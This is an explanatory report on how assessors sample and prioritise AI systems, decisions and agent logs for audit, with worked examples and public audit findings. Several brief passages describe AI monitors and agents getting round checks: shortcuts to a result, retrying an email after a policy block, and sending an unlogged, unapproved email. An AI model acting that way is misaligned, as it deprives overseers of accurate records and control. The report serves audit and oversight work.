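# Sampling and effort allocation in audits of many AI systems

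## What auditing by sample means for a large set of AI systems

Audit sampling means inspecting some items in a large set to draw a conclusion about all of them. Accountants have long done this because nobody can check every invoice of a large company. People who oversee AI now have the same problem. A bank or government department may run hundreds of AI systems that score loan applications, sort job candidates, answer customers or write software, and a regulator may be responsible for every such system in a sector. The systems an assessor is responsible for make up that assessor's portfolio. The assessor can examine only a small part of it closely and has to decide which part.

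*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based assessment, usually of whether something complies with a standard or a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, uses "evaluation" broadly to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Monitoring is continuous. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which AI models called monitors screen the records of other AI systems at work and flag suspicious activity for people to examine. An audit can draw on both evaluations and monitoring. A firm's own audit department or outsiders can carry it out, though Verma and colleagues note that the public trusts internal audits less, partly because firms rarely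 share the results.

### Which systems, which decisions, which logs

When a city uses AI to decide on housing benefit, an assessor must first choose whether to examine that system at all, given everything else in the portfolio. If so, the assessor must pick some of its decisions to check, which means pulling each application, working out the right answer and comparing it with the system's. The assessor must also choose which logs to read, since there are far more than anyone will read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines logs as any records that arise when someone uses an AI system, including inputs, responses, calls to other software, timestamps and error codes.

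Logs matter most for agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. One task from start to finish is a run, and the record of a run is its transcript. An agent can improperly reach a result that looks fine, and an assessor who checked only results would pass that run. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

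Making one of these choices well doesn't make up for making another badly. For example, an assessor who reviews a thousand decisions by the housing system can learn a good deal about that system, but nothing about the systems that nobody examined.

### An invented portfolio, and the cost of reading everything

The worked examples from here on use one invented portfolio of 600 systems. Twenty are agents, which together complete 2,000 runs a month. Another 130 make a total of 50,000 decisions a month about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The remaining 450 are low-stakes tools, such as summarisers and translation aids, which together produce 1,000,000 outputs a month.

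Whether people could check everything depends on how many minutes each item takes, which has been measured for agent runs. *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts with the errors marked, reports that annotators needed 30 minutes on average for a transcript of a general assistant task and 40 for one of a software repair task. Four rounds of checking, at 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The table uses the lowest of these figures. It also assumes ten minutes for a decision and one minute for a tool's output, which are modest estimates.

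| Group | Systems | Items a month | Minutes per item | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 2,000 runs | 30 | 1,000 |
| Systems deciding about people | 130 | 50,000 decisions | 10 | 8,333 |
| Low-stakes tools | 450 | 1,000,000 outputs | 1 | 16,667 |
| Whole portfolio | 600 | 1,052,000 | | 26,000 |

An auditor day is one working day of one auditor. At eight hours per day, 26,000 hours a month is 3,250 auditor days, which would take about 160 full-time auditors. A team of five could do 3% of the work.

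Six or seven full-time readers is probably too low an estimate for the agents. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of why search agents fail, a failed run averages 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 50,000 words, or more than three hours at an ordinary reading pace. Reading two thousand such runs a month would take about 6,500 hours. In that study, an AI model first proposed where the errors might be, and a person then confirmed, corrected or rejected each proposal. The annotators' guideline calls reading cold from end to end "prohibitively slow". AI monitors are also now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

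### What counts as a sample

The most careful definitions come from financial auditing. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors. Its *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British text of an international standard, defines audit sampling as applying audit procedures to less than 100% of the items in a population, "such that all sampling units have a chance of selection", to give the auditor a reasonable basis for conclusions about the whole population. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 2315* has much the same definition but emphasizes the auditor's purpose. The auditor must intend to evaluate some characteristic of the whole population, so looking at a few transactions just to learn how a business works is not sampling.

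Not every partial inspection is a sample. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which compares practice at seven large firms, lists three ways to select items for testing: take all of them, take specific ones, or sample. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, and to exclude those items from the group they sample. An assessor might well treat some of the 20 agents that way. For the rest, whether to sample depends on how the time and cost of examining everything compare with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If the harm is large enough, the auditor has to examine everything.

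The population is the full set of items the assessor wants to reach a conclusion about. The sampling frame is the list the assessor actually draws from, which may miss part of the population. The sampling unit is the item drawn, which can be a system, a decision or a run.

The choice of unit has large effects. A random sample of 60 of the 600 systems would include about two agents. A random sample of 1,000 of the month's 1,052,000 items would also include about two agent runs, and most of it would be translations and summaries, because the low-stakes tools produce 95% of the items. The standard remedy is to divide the population into strata, groups of similar items, and sample each separately. However, as the FRC points out, an auditor can project results from one stratum only to the items in that stratum.

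An assessor can select items at random or by judgement. In random selection, every item has a known probability of entering the sample. If the assessor repeats the draw each period, an item's audit rate is the probability that it is inspected in that period. In judgemental selection, the assessor picks items that seem typical or informative. The FRC uses the term "statistical sampling" only for work in which the auditor both selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results.

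Both standards allow either approach. Accountants can accept judgement partly because the sample is one source of evidence among several, alongside tests of a company's controls and analysis of its data. Even so, the FRC's review of the seven firms found some teams that had overestimated what their other work showed and had selected too few items to support a conclusion. An assessor of AI systems will often have less other evidence, so a known probability of selection is more useful.

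### Bad luck, and errors that no sample size cures

Sampling error is the difference between a sample and the population that arises by chance. Suppose 30 of the 600 systems, or 5%, have some fault. A random sample of 60 will contain three of them on average. In about nine draws out of ten it will contain between one and five, so the assessor's estimate will be between 2% and 8%. In 4% of draws it will contain none. A larger sample narrows the range, and the assessor can calculate in advance by how much.

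Other errors stay the same size no matter how many items the assessor draws. Auditors call the risk of such errors nonsampling risk, and one source of it is an incomplete list. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who confirms the recorded debts of customers can't discover the unrecorded ones. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents when checking for unrecorded sales. Similarly, a chatbot that a department bought without telling anyone isn't on the list of 600 systems, so the assessor can't select it, whether drawing 60 systems or all 600.

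The FRC has auditors gather evidence that a population is complete before they rely on a sample from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the task of confirming that a developer has left out nothing material the "completeness problem", and treats it as the core challenge for high-assurance audits. Completeness also matters for monitoring. monika_j and Hobbhahn list six claims about a developer's monitors for outside evaluators to test. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses AI internally.

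The other error that can't be eliminated is a reviewer missing a fault in an item they inspect. A reviewer's sensitivity is the probability that they notice the fault when they inspect a faulty item, and for long transcripts it may be well below 100%. Across the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. Summaries shortened the records but could hide the errors.

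The results from *TRAIL* are more encouraging. Researchers rechecked 63 of its transcripts and changed the labels on only 5% to 6% of the steps. But the annotators worked from a fixed list of error types and spent half an hour or more on each transcript, and two readers can agree while both overlook the same error. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible, which looks optimistic for agent transcripts.

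### One faulty system among 600

Suppose exactly one of the 600 systems in the portfolio has a serious fault, and the assessor doesn't know which. If the assessor examines 60 systems chosen at random, the chance that the faulty one is among them is 60/600, or 10%. To raise that chance to 90%, the assessor would have to examine 540 systems.

The probability is as high as 10% only if reviewers never miss a fault that is in front of them. If they notice it only 70% of the time, the probability falls to 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. This 7% is the detection probability, the chance that the audit as a whole finds at least one fault if faults exist at a stated rate.

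The same 60 systems are very likely to include at least one with a common fault. If 30 systems have the fault, the chance is 96%. If a fault doesn't appear in 60 random systems, that is therefore good evidence that it is not widespread, but almost no evidence that it is absent.

### Three aims that call for different samples

Whether 60 random systems make a good sample depends on the purpose of the audit. Often the aim is to estimate how common a fault is, for instance how many of the 50,000 monthly decisions about people are wrong. This requires random selection with known probabilities. The sample has to include ordinary cases in their proper proportion, because an estimate from the alarming ones alone would be far too high.

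An assessor who wants to find at least one serious fault should do nearly the opposite and look where faults are likely. For agent transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit errors or came close to their step limits, and at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Prior knowledge can help a lot. Suppose the assessor has good reason to think that the one faulty system is among a particular 120. If the assessor is right, 60 systems drawn at random from those 120 will include it with probability 50%, five times the earlier figure, but if the assessor is wrong, the probability is zero.

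Deterrence depends on what the audited party (the team, company or agency whose systems the assessor inspects) expects before the inspection. If an assessor announces in January which 60 systems it will inspect that year, the owners of the other 540 know those systems won't be inspected and have less reason to be careful with them. For a sample to deter, every party must have a real chance of being selected, and none can be able to predict whether it will be.

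One audit can serve more than one of these aims, but the assessor has to treat the results for each separately. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of the month's 2,000 agent runs and reviewers find serious faults in 12 of them. The search succeeded in finding faults, but the assessor can't report that 30% of runs are faulty, because the monitor selected those 40 for looking bad. A rate of 0.6% (12 in 2,000) isn't safe to report either, because nobody has reviewed the other 1,960. Dubois and colleagues advise people who validate such screening tools to review a sample of the unflagged items too. Here, reviewing a random sample of the 1,960 would give the assessor a first idea of how many faults the monitor missed.

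## Listing the systems, decisions and logs

The calculations so far assumed that the list of 600 systems was complete. An assessor usually gets such a list from the organisation that runs the systems, and the people who compile it may not know about every system or may think that some don't count. The US federal government is the best-documented example. The law requires its agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and outside reviewers have checked some of the lists.

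### What the US federal inventory contains and omits

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), each entry is a "use case", a specific scenario in which AI serves the agency's work. Agencies must list both the AI they buy and the AI they build, from development until retirement. The rules exempt the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most research. An agency may report each of 20 common uses, such as summarising reports or generating code, just once for the whole agency, unless the use is high-impact.

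The 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a 105% increase from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and a 69% increase. A 69% increase implies about 2,130 use cases in 2024, while GovExec gives 1,757.

A list of AI uses can grow because an organization changes what it counts. NASA listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, the second-largest total of any agency. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it had started to include research and development projects it previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

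The entries also have gaps. Some agencies don't give each use case a permanent identifier, so Brookings had to match entries across the two years by agency and name, and could match only a little over 1,000. An assessor with such a list can't easily tell whether an agency has retired last year's faulty system or renamed it. Agencies also left out some of the required information about how they manage risks for more than 85% of the high-impact use cases in operation.

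Finding what is missing from a list requires looking beyond it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did this for the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's internal inventory had 126 active use cases as of June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. In December 2024, the IRS published only 49 use cases when its internal list had 107.

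GAO found that the IRS often listed use cases late. The IRS had started 43 of them before August 2022 but did not list them until 2023 or later. A system for spotting possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, did not appear until June 2025. With delays like these, the newest systems are the most likely to be missing from a sampling frame, and they have also had the least scrutiny.

Other tools were not on the list, including several AI tools that IRS criminal investigators had for gathering online information to build cases. Also missing was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. The staff responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had a governance process for AI but not that it covered contractors' tools. Officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. These are not minor tools, so an assessor shouldn't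 assume that unlisted systems resemble the listed ones or are less important.

A public register can be much less complete than an internal list. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), auditors asked 70 government organisations and learned of 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Some of the gap may be due to the 167 systems that were still experimental, but even with those excluded, the register would have covered only about 8% of the rest.

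### Checking the list against other records

To test an inventory, the assessor needs records kept for another purpose, preferably by people who didn't compile the inventory. The assessor compares the two and asks about every AI system that is in the records but not in the inventory.

The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's AI inventory omitted a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Federal contracting documents record a $300,000 deal from January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company, for an "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", so anyone who compared the agency's AI-related contracts with its inventory would have had reason to ask about the pilot. The inspector general told the agency to collect all its use cases at least once a year.

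The IRS had not made that comparison when GAO asked in May 2025. Procurement officials pointed out that contracts often specify the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. But an official who had tried keyword searches considered them feasible, and GAO suggested writing the search terms with the team that manages the inventory. Keyword searches probably won't catch a case like ID.me's, where the agency buys identity checks and the vendor decides how to do them, so the assessor also has to ask vendors.

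Purchasing records also miss systems that nobody bought. An assessor can look for these in network traffic, API keys (codes that let a program use a model over the internet) and compute accounts, which show who uses the organisation's processors and for what.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records | Tools and services that someone bought | Free tools, in-house systems, AI that a contract doesn't mention |
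| Network traffic | Staff and software that connect to known AI services | AI inside a vendor's ordinary software |
| API keys | In-house programs that call an outside model | Separate systems that share one key |
| Compute accounts | Models that the organisation trains or runs itself | Models that a vendor runs |

Records of compute use matter most at companies that develop AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may not know by default about a large training run or an internal deployment that the company hasn't announced. Auditors can check the company's list of projects against its total compute use. If the listed projects account for 85% of the processor hours, they can ask what used the other 15%. A company that can't answer may have lost track of its own activities or be hiding something.

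### Estimating how many systems are missing

Comparing two lists also gives an estimate of what both miss. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark the fish in one catch, then use the share of marked fish in a second catch to estimate what share of the population they marked.

Suppose the assessor searches purchasing records and network traffic without looking at the inventory and finds 150 AI systems, of which 120 are among the 600 in the inventory. The inventory seems to cover 120/150, or 80%, of the systems that exist, so the total is about 600/0.80 = 750. In general, if two lists have n₁ and n₂ systems, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. In this example, about 150 systems are missing from the inventory. The search found 30 of them, so about 120 are in neither source. Allowing for chance in the search, the 95% range for the total is roughly 700 to 820.

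The formula assumes that systems on the inventory are no more likely than others to turn up in the search, which is often false. A system with a large contract and an attentive owner tends to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A tool that an employee runs on a personal account and laptop may appear in neither, and the formula gives 750 whether there are 50 such tools or 500. It is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum.

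Errors in the inventory can instead make the estimate too high. If 40 of the 600 entries are for systems that no longer run or were never AI, removing them lowers the estimated total to 560 × 150 / 120 = 700. When GAO reviewed the 2022 inventories of 20 federal agencies, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

### What to count as one item

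Every list needs a rule about where one item ends and the next begins. A list of models would be the shortest, since hundreds of systems may run on the same few, but it would leave out the instructions, tools and filters that affect how a model behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm as part of an agent. Good controls can also keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. Testing the model alone can therefore make a system seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

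The assessor could instead list configured systems, each consisting of a model with its instructions, tools, permissions and filters. The assessor must make sure the version tested is the one in use. One system can also serve several purposes. The IRS originally built one of its models to help choose tax returns to audit for research. Two other units now use it to choose returns that may break the rules. The inventory had a single entry for all these uses, and GAO argued for separate entries because the uses affect different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed, since all the uses had a similar goal.

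GAO's approach is better for sampling. An assessor can combine entries that turn out to be alike, but if one entry covers several uses, the assessor may examine one use and never learn about the others. This favours listing each deployment separately, where a deployment is one configured system in one use.

General-purpose chat tools don't fit this scheme well. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) describes the problem at the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose inventory had 367 use cases, 215 of them high-impact. The department had not classified its chatbots as high-impact. Yet when its inspector general analysed 135 prompts that staff had shared, 79 were clinical, as TechTarget reported, and 56 of those were for drafting clinical notes. The department says that AI only supports clinicians and that staff make all decisions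 about care. The 135 prompts may not be typical, so they can't establish what share of all use is clinical, but they show that one entry for a chatbot can cover very different uses, which an assessor can find only by sampling the prompts.

If the sampling unit is a decision, the list may leave out cases in which the system never reached one. Suppose a city's housing-benefit system silently drops applications it classifies as incomplete. No sample of its decisions will include a wrongly dropped application, so the assessor has to sample from the applications the city received.

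The run is the natural unit for agents, but one agent may hand part of its task to another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the log records the second agent's request to an outside service but not that the first agent started the task. If the software stores the two parts as separate runs, a reviewer who draws the second sees an action without the reason for it. A shared identifier would let the reviewer retrieve both parts.

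### Portfolio blindness

Even with a good list, an assessor may look only at the best-known system on it, a mistake that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "portfolio blindness". An AI developer rarely has just one model. It may also have experimental models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and copies running in a customer's own data centre. Its staff may use internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

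An audit could correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled without examining a much riskier system elsewhere in the company. Readers would learn little about the company as a whole from that finding. According to the proposal, such gaps occur because auditors tend to examine what is easiest to see, often without intending to. An internal prototype may lack the documentation and the team used to answering questions that a public product usually has.

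*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors reach conclusions about whole companies rather than single systems, and that they examine more of a company's systems at the paper's higher levels of assurance. This costs more and requires access that developers may not want to give. A cheaper audit of only the flagship system can still be useful if the auditor lists the company's other systems and says that the conclusion doesn't apply to them.

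A bank can make the same mistake with its customer chatbot. In the invented portfolio, the assessor might audit the best-known of the 20 agents and find no faults, but another agent may have permission to move money.

### What a log has to contain

Once the assessor has chosen a run or decision, the log has to contain enough to support a finding. Nian and colleagues say an auditor must be able to establish what an agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

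Many logs lack the detail needed to reconstruct what a system did. If a log records that an agent queried a database, but not the query terms or the data that came back, nobody can reconstruct the action. Nian and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of relevant actions that are in the log and the share of necessary details kept for each one.

In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

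They also prove a result about missing fields. If checking a rule requires information that none of the relevant log entries contains, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. In the invented portfolio, for instance, the assessor may want to know whether a person approved every email that the agents sent outside the organisation. If the logs have no field for approvals, reading all 2,000 of the month's transcripts won't answer the question. The assessor should therefore check which fields the logs contain before deciding how many runs to read.

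Some uses of AI may leave no official record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that under new guidance from the US National Archives, records retention rules don't cover AI that federal staff use for "personal convenience". In the EU, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the Act's article on logging doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

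### Why an untampered log can be incomplete

Nian and colleagues grade protection against log tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry (a short code calculated from its contents), so if an entry is changed later, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders verify the entries. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which seems a small delay.

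All of this protects only the entries that someone wrote. Zhao illustrates the gap with an invented law-firm agent that emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which all such emails must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The valid signature doesn't help to determine which of these happened.

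Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of March that are identical except that in one, the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees the same entries in both cases, so the log alone can't justify concluding that a person approved every email. The auditor needs a record that the agent and its team don't write, such as the gateway's.

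In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

The remedy is to compare the two records in both directions. Tracing emails from the gateway to the agent's log reveals missing entries, and tracing from the log to the gateway reveals entries for emails that never went out. At least part of the sample should also come from the gateway, because the fourth email can't be selected from the agent's log.

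Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The firm's policy required approval on its authorisation server, but one of the March emails had only a confirmation in the agent's chat window. If the server's records are complete, that email alone disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would have to account for every email that month. If the relevant server log is lost, Zhao calls the question undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate problem, because a missing approval record doesn't prove that nobody approved the email.

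Zhao's proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and that the audited party can't alter it. The method hasn't been tested on real agents. An agent with web access might send a file through a website, and the mail gateway would have no record of it, so the assessor needs an independent record for each important kind of action.

### When similar systems can form one group

To divide the portfolio into strata, the assessor must decide which systems are alike. Certifiers of management systems face a similar problem when a company has many offices or factories. They follow a rule in the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rule. A certifier may visit a sample of the sites if they all carry out the same activity, and must document the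 reasons for the sampling plan. If the sites do different things, sampling "is not appropriate".

AI systems that share a base model do not necessarily perform the same activity. Suppose all 20 agents in the invented portfolio use one model. Eight search internal documents and draft answers, seven can also send email, and five can change customers' accounts. If the assessor treats them as one group and examines six at random, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes none of the five that can change accounts. Even if it includes one of them, clean results for the other agents sampled are little evidence of whether the remaining four make unauthorised changes. The assessor should treat the three kinds of agent as separate strata.

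Even the eight search agents may not be alike, because permissions to read data matter as well as permissions to act. If seven can read only product manuals and one can read personnel files, that one could leak information the others can't access.

If the assessor divides the agents so finely that each group has only one member, there is nothing left to sample. How finely to divide them depends on what the assessor wants to know. If the concern is that the base model gives wrong answers about tax law, agents that answer similar tax questions with the same instructions and sources can form one group, even if some of them can also send email. If the concern is unauthorised payments, tools and permissions matter more than the model. The same 20 agents may need different groupings for different audits, so it is worth recording each agent's model, tools and permissions in the inventory from the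 start.

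## Ranking systems by risk

Once the inventory records what each system does and is allowed to do, the assessor can decide which systems to inspect first. Assessors usually use a risk score, a number or grade that combines how likely a system is to go wrong with how much harm would follow. The assessor chooses factors, rates every system on each, combines the ratings into a score, and inspects systems from the highest score down until time runs out.

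From 2013 to 2020, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority ranked people's applications, rather than AI systems, by risk. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), describes the procedure. A model picked out the applications most likely to contain errors, and staff checked those by hand. When few staff were available, they checked only the applications with the highest risk. The office stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law, and the Dutch data protection authority found that its use of nationality was discriminatory. People choose the factors that determine a ranking, so it can be less objective than it looks. Inspection results are the only way to tell whether a high score predicts faults.

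### What US bank regulators count as model risk

In April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risk from models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A method for estimating the chance that a borrower defaults would qualify. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

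A model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure exposure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio affected. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

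A model's materiality depends on its exposure and purpose, and a high level of either can be enough to call for more rigorous oversight. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The model's overall risk is its inherent risk considered in light of its materiality.

Suppose a bank has a simple model with good data that sets prices for $40 billion of mortgages, and an elaborate model with poor data that forecasts how many customers will visit each branch. The branch model has more inherent risk, but the mortgage model probably deserves attention first because an error in it would cost far more. If the bank then starts using the branch model to decide which branches to close, that model becomes more material, even though the model itself has not changed.

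The guidance contains no formula, so each bank has to decide how to weigh these things. It says that banks should assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate risk arises when models depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods, so that one problem affects several at once. For example, 30 credit models might all assume that house prices never fall by more than 10% in a year. Each could have a moderate risk score, but a 20% fall would make all 30 unreliable.

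An assessor of AI systems can use these ideas, but the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses loans to a few thousand people may cost the bank very little, so an assessor concerned about those people needs a separate factor for harm to them.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must cover these with their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of both. In the invented portfolio, the exclusion would remove all 20 agents and probably most of the 450 low-stakes tools, since summarisers and translation aids are now usually generative. Exposure and purpose would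 still apply to an agent, but inherent risk would have to include what the agent has permission to do.

### Risk classes in law and official guidance

Laws usually sort systems into a few classes instead of scoring them. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most alone. A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment or access to essential services, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that already requires an outside conformity assessment under EU law.

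An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies and authorities classify systems consistently.

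A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though it serves a listed purpose. In the amendment, the European Union simplified registration for these systems but kept it mandatory. The provider must also document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see that documentation. An assessor can therefore draw a sample from the systems that providers have exempted.

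The US government has a single "high-impact" category for its own AI. It replaced separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It lists 15 areas in which agencies must presume that such AI is high-impact, including policing, patient diagnosis and loans. An agency official can decide that a particular use in these areas doesn't meet the definition, but must do so in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it. They must stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements, unless they have a waiver.

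A yes-or-no test works for deciding which systems legal duties apply to, but it does little to help an assessor decide which to inspect first. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an assessor with time for 20 inspections would still have to choose among 215 high-impact use cases.

EU rules on medical devices tie sampling more closely to risk class. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019) is for notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices. For the riskiest devices and most implants, the notified body must examine the technical file of every device. For other class IIb devices, it must examine the file of at least one device from each "generic device group" before it issues a certificate. For the less risky class IIa, it needs to examine only one from each category, a broader grouping. The guidance has a parallel scheme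 for laboratory tests.

After that, the certifier should examine 15% of the devices in each group or category over the life of the certificate, which is at most five years. For a manufacturer with 40 devices in one group, the certifier would examine six files. A footnote in the 2019 text allowed as little as 5% in the first round. A December 2024 revision changed only that footnote, according to QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*.

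The class determines how many devices the certifier examines, but the examination is equally thorough for all of them. Within a group, the certifier usually examines new kinds of device before well-known technology, and it has to record why it chose each device. It shouldn't examine the same device twice in one certificate period while others remain unexamined, unless safety reports or other information make that necessary.

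This combination of classes, groups and ranking would suit AI systems well, but the 15% rate would be too low. At 15% every five years, a certifier would need more than 30 years to examine every device, even if it never repeated one, and few AI systems will stay the same for even a year.

### How the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit did not use a numerical score when it selected government algorithms for a detailed audit in 2022. It started from the list that ministries and agencies had supplied on request for its earlier report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021). That list had 86 algorithms, according to the trade publication Computable. The auditors added others from press reports, a research institute's survey, the national ombudsman and colleagues who audit ministries, so they did not depend entirely on what the audited parties had declared.

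The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) gives the criteria for selecting the nine algorithms. The auditors looked for algorithms that had a large impact on citizens or businesses and algorithms where they thought irresponsible use was most likely. They also wanted a range of policy areas and types of algorithm, from decision trees to image recognition. Each algorithm had to be in use, which ruled out pilots and two systems the auditors had initially selected.

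At least two auditors rated every safeguard for each algorithm as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk by default, though the auditors could lower that rating if the context or other measures justified it. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer, an algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one of the main points, so good privacy protection could not make up for poor control over who could change the code.

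Three of the nine passed: the algorithms for sending traffic fines to the right address, checking welfare payments and assessing medical fitness to drive. The other six failed, and none of the six organisations knew whether only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The agency that checks passport photos had outsourced its algorithm and couldn't verify that it worked properly. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely.

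Technical complexity would have been a poor guide to how these algorithms could affect people. Four of the nine, all technically simple, made some decisions without an official, including on housing benefit and state pensions. Three of those four failed. Yet neither SR 26-2 nor OMB's definition of AI covers software that only follows fixed rules, so both would probably exclude a decision tree for housing benefit.

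The court warned that its results don't support general conclusions about government algorithms, because it had selected the nine for their risk. The requirement that an algorithm be in use would matter more now, since more than a third of the 433 AI systems the court counted in 2024 were still experimental.

### Which factors the assessor can measure

For AI systems, seven factors seem most useful. Some of them the assessor can measure, while others depend on what the audited party declares.

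| Factor | What the assessor can measure | What the audited party declares |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Decisions or users in the logs | People affected indirectly |
| Reversibility | Time taken to correct past errors | How serious a lasting error would be |
| Permissions | Access settings and credentials | Why the system needs each permission |
| Autonomy | Share of outputs that staff change or reject | How carefully staff check the rest |
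| Novelty | Dates of launch and of updates | Whether an update was important |
| Incident history | Complaints, appeals and recorded failures | Incidents that nobody recorded |
| Time since last audit | The assessor's own records | Nothing |

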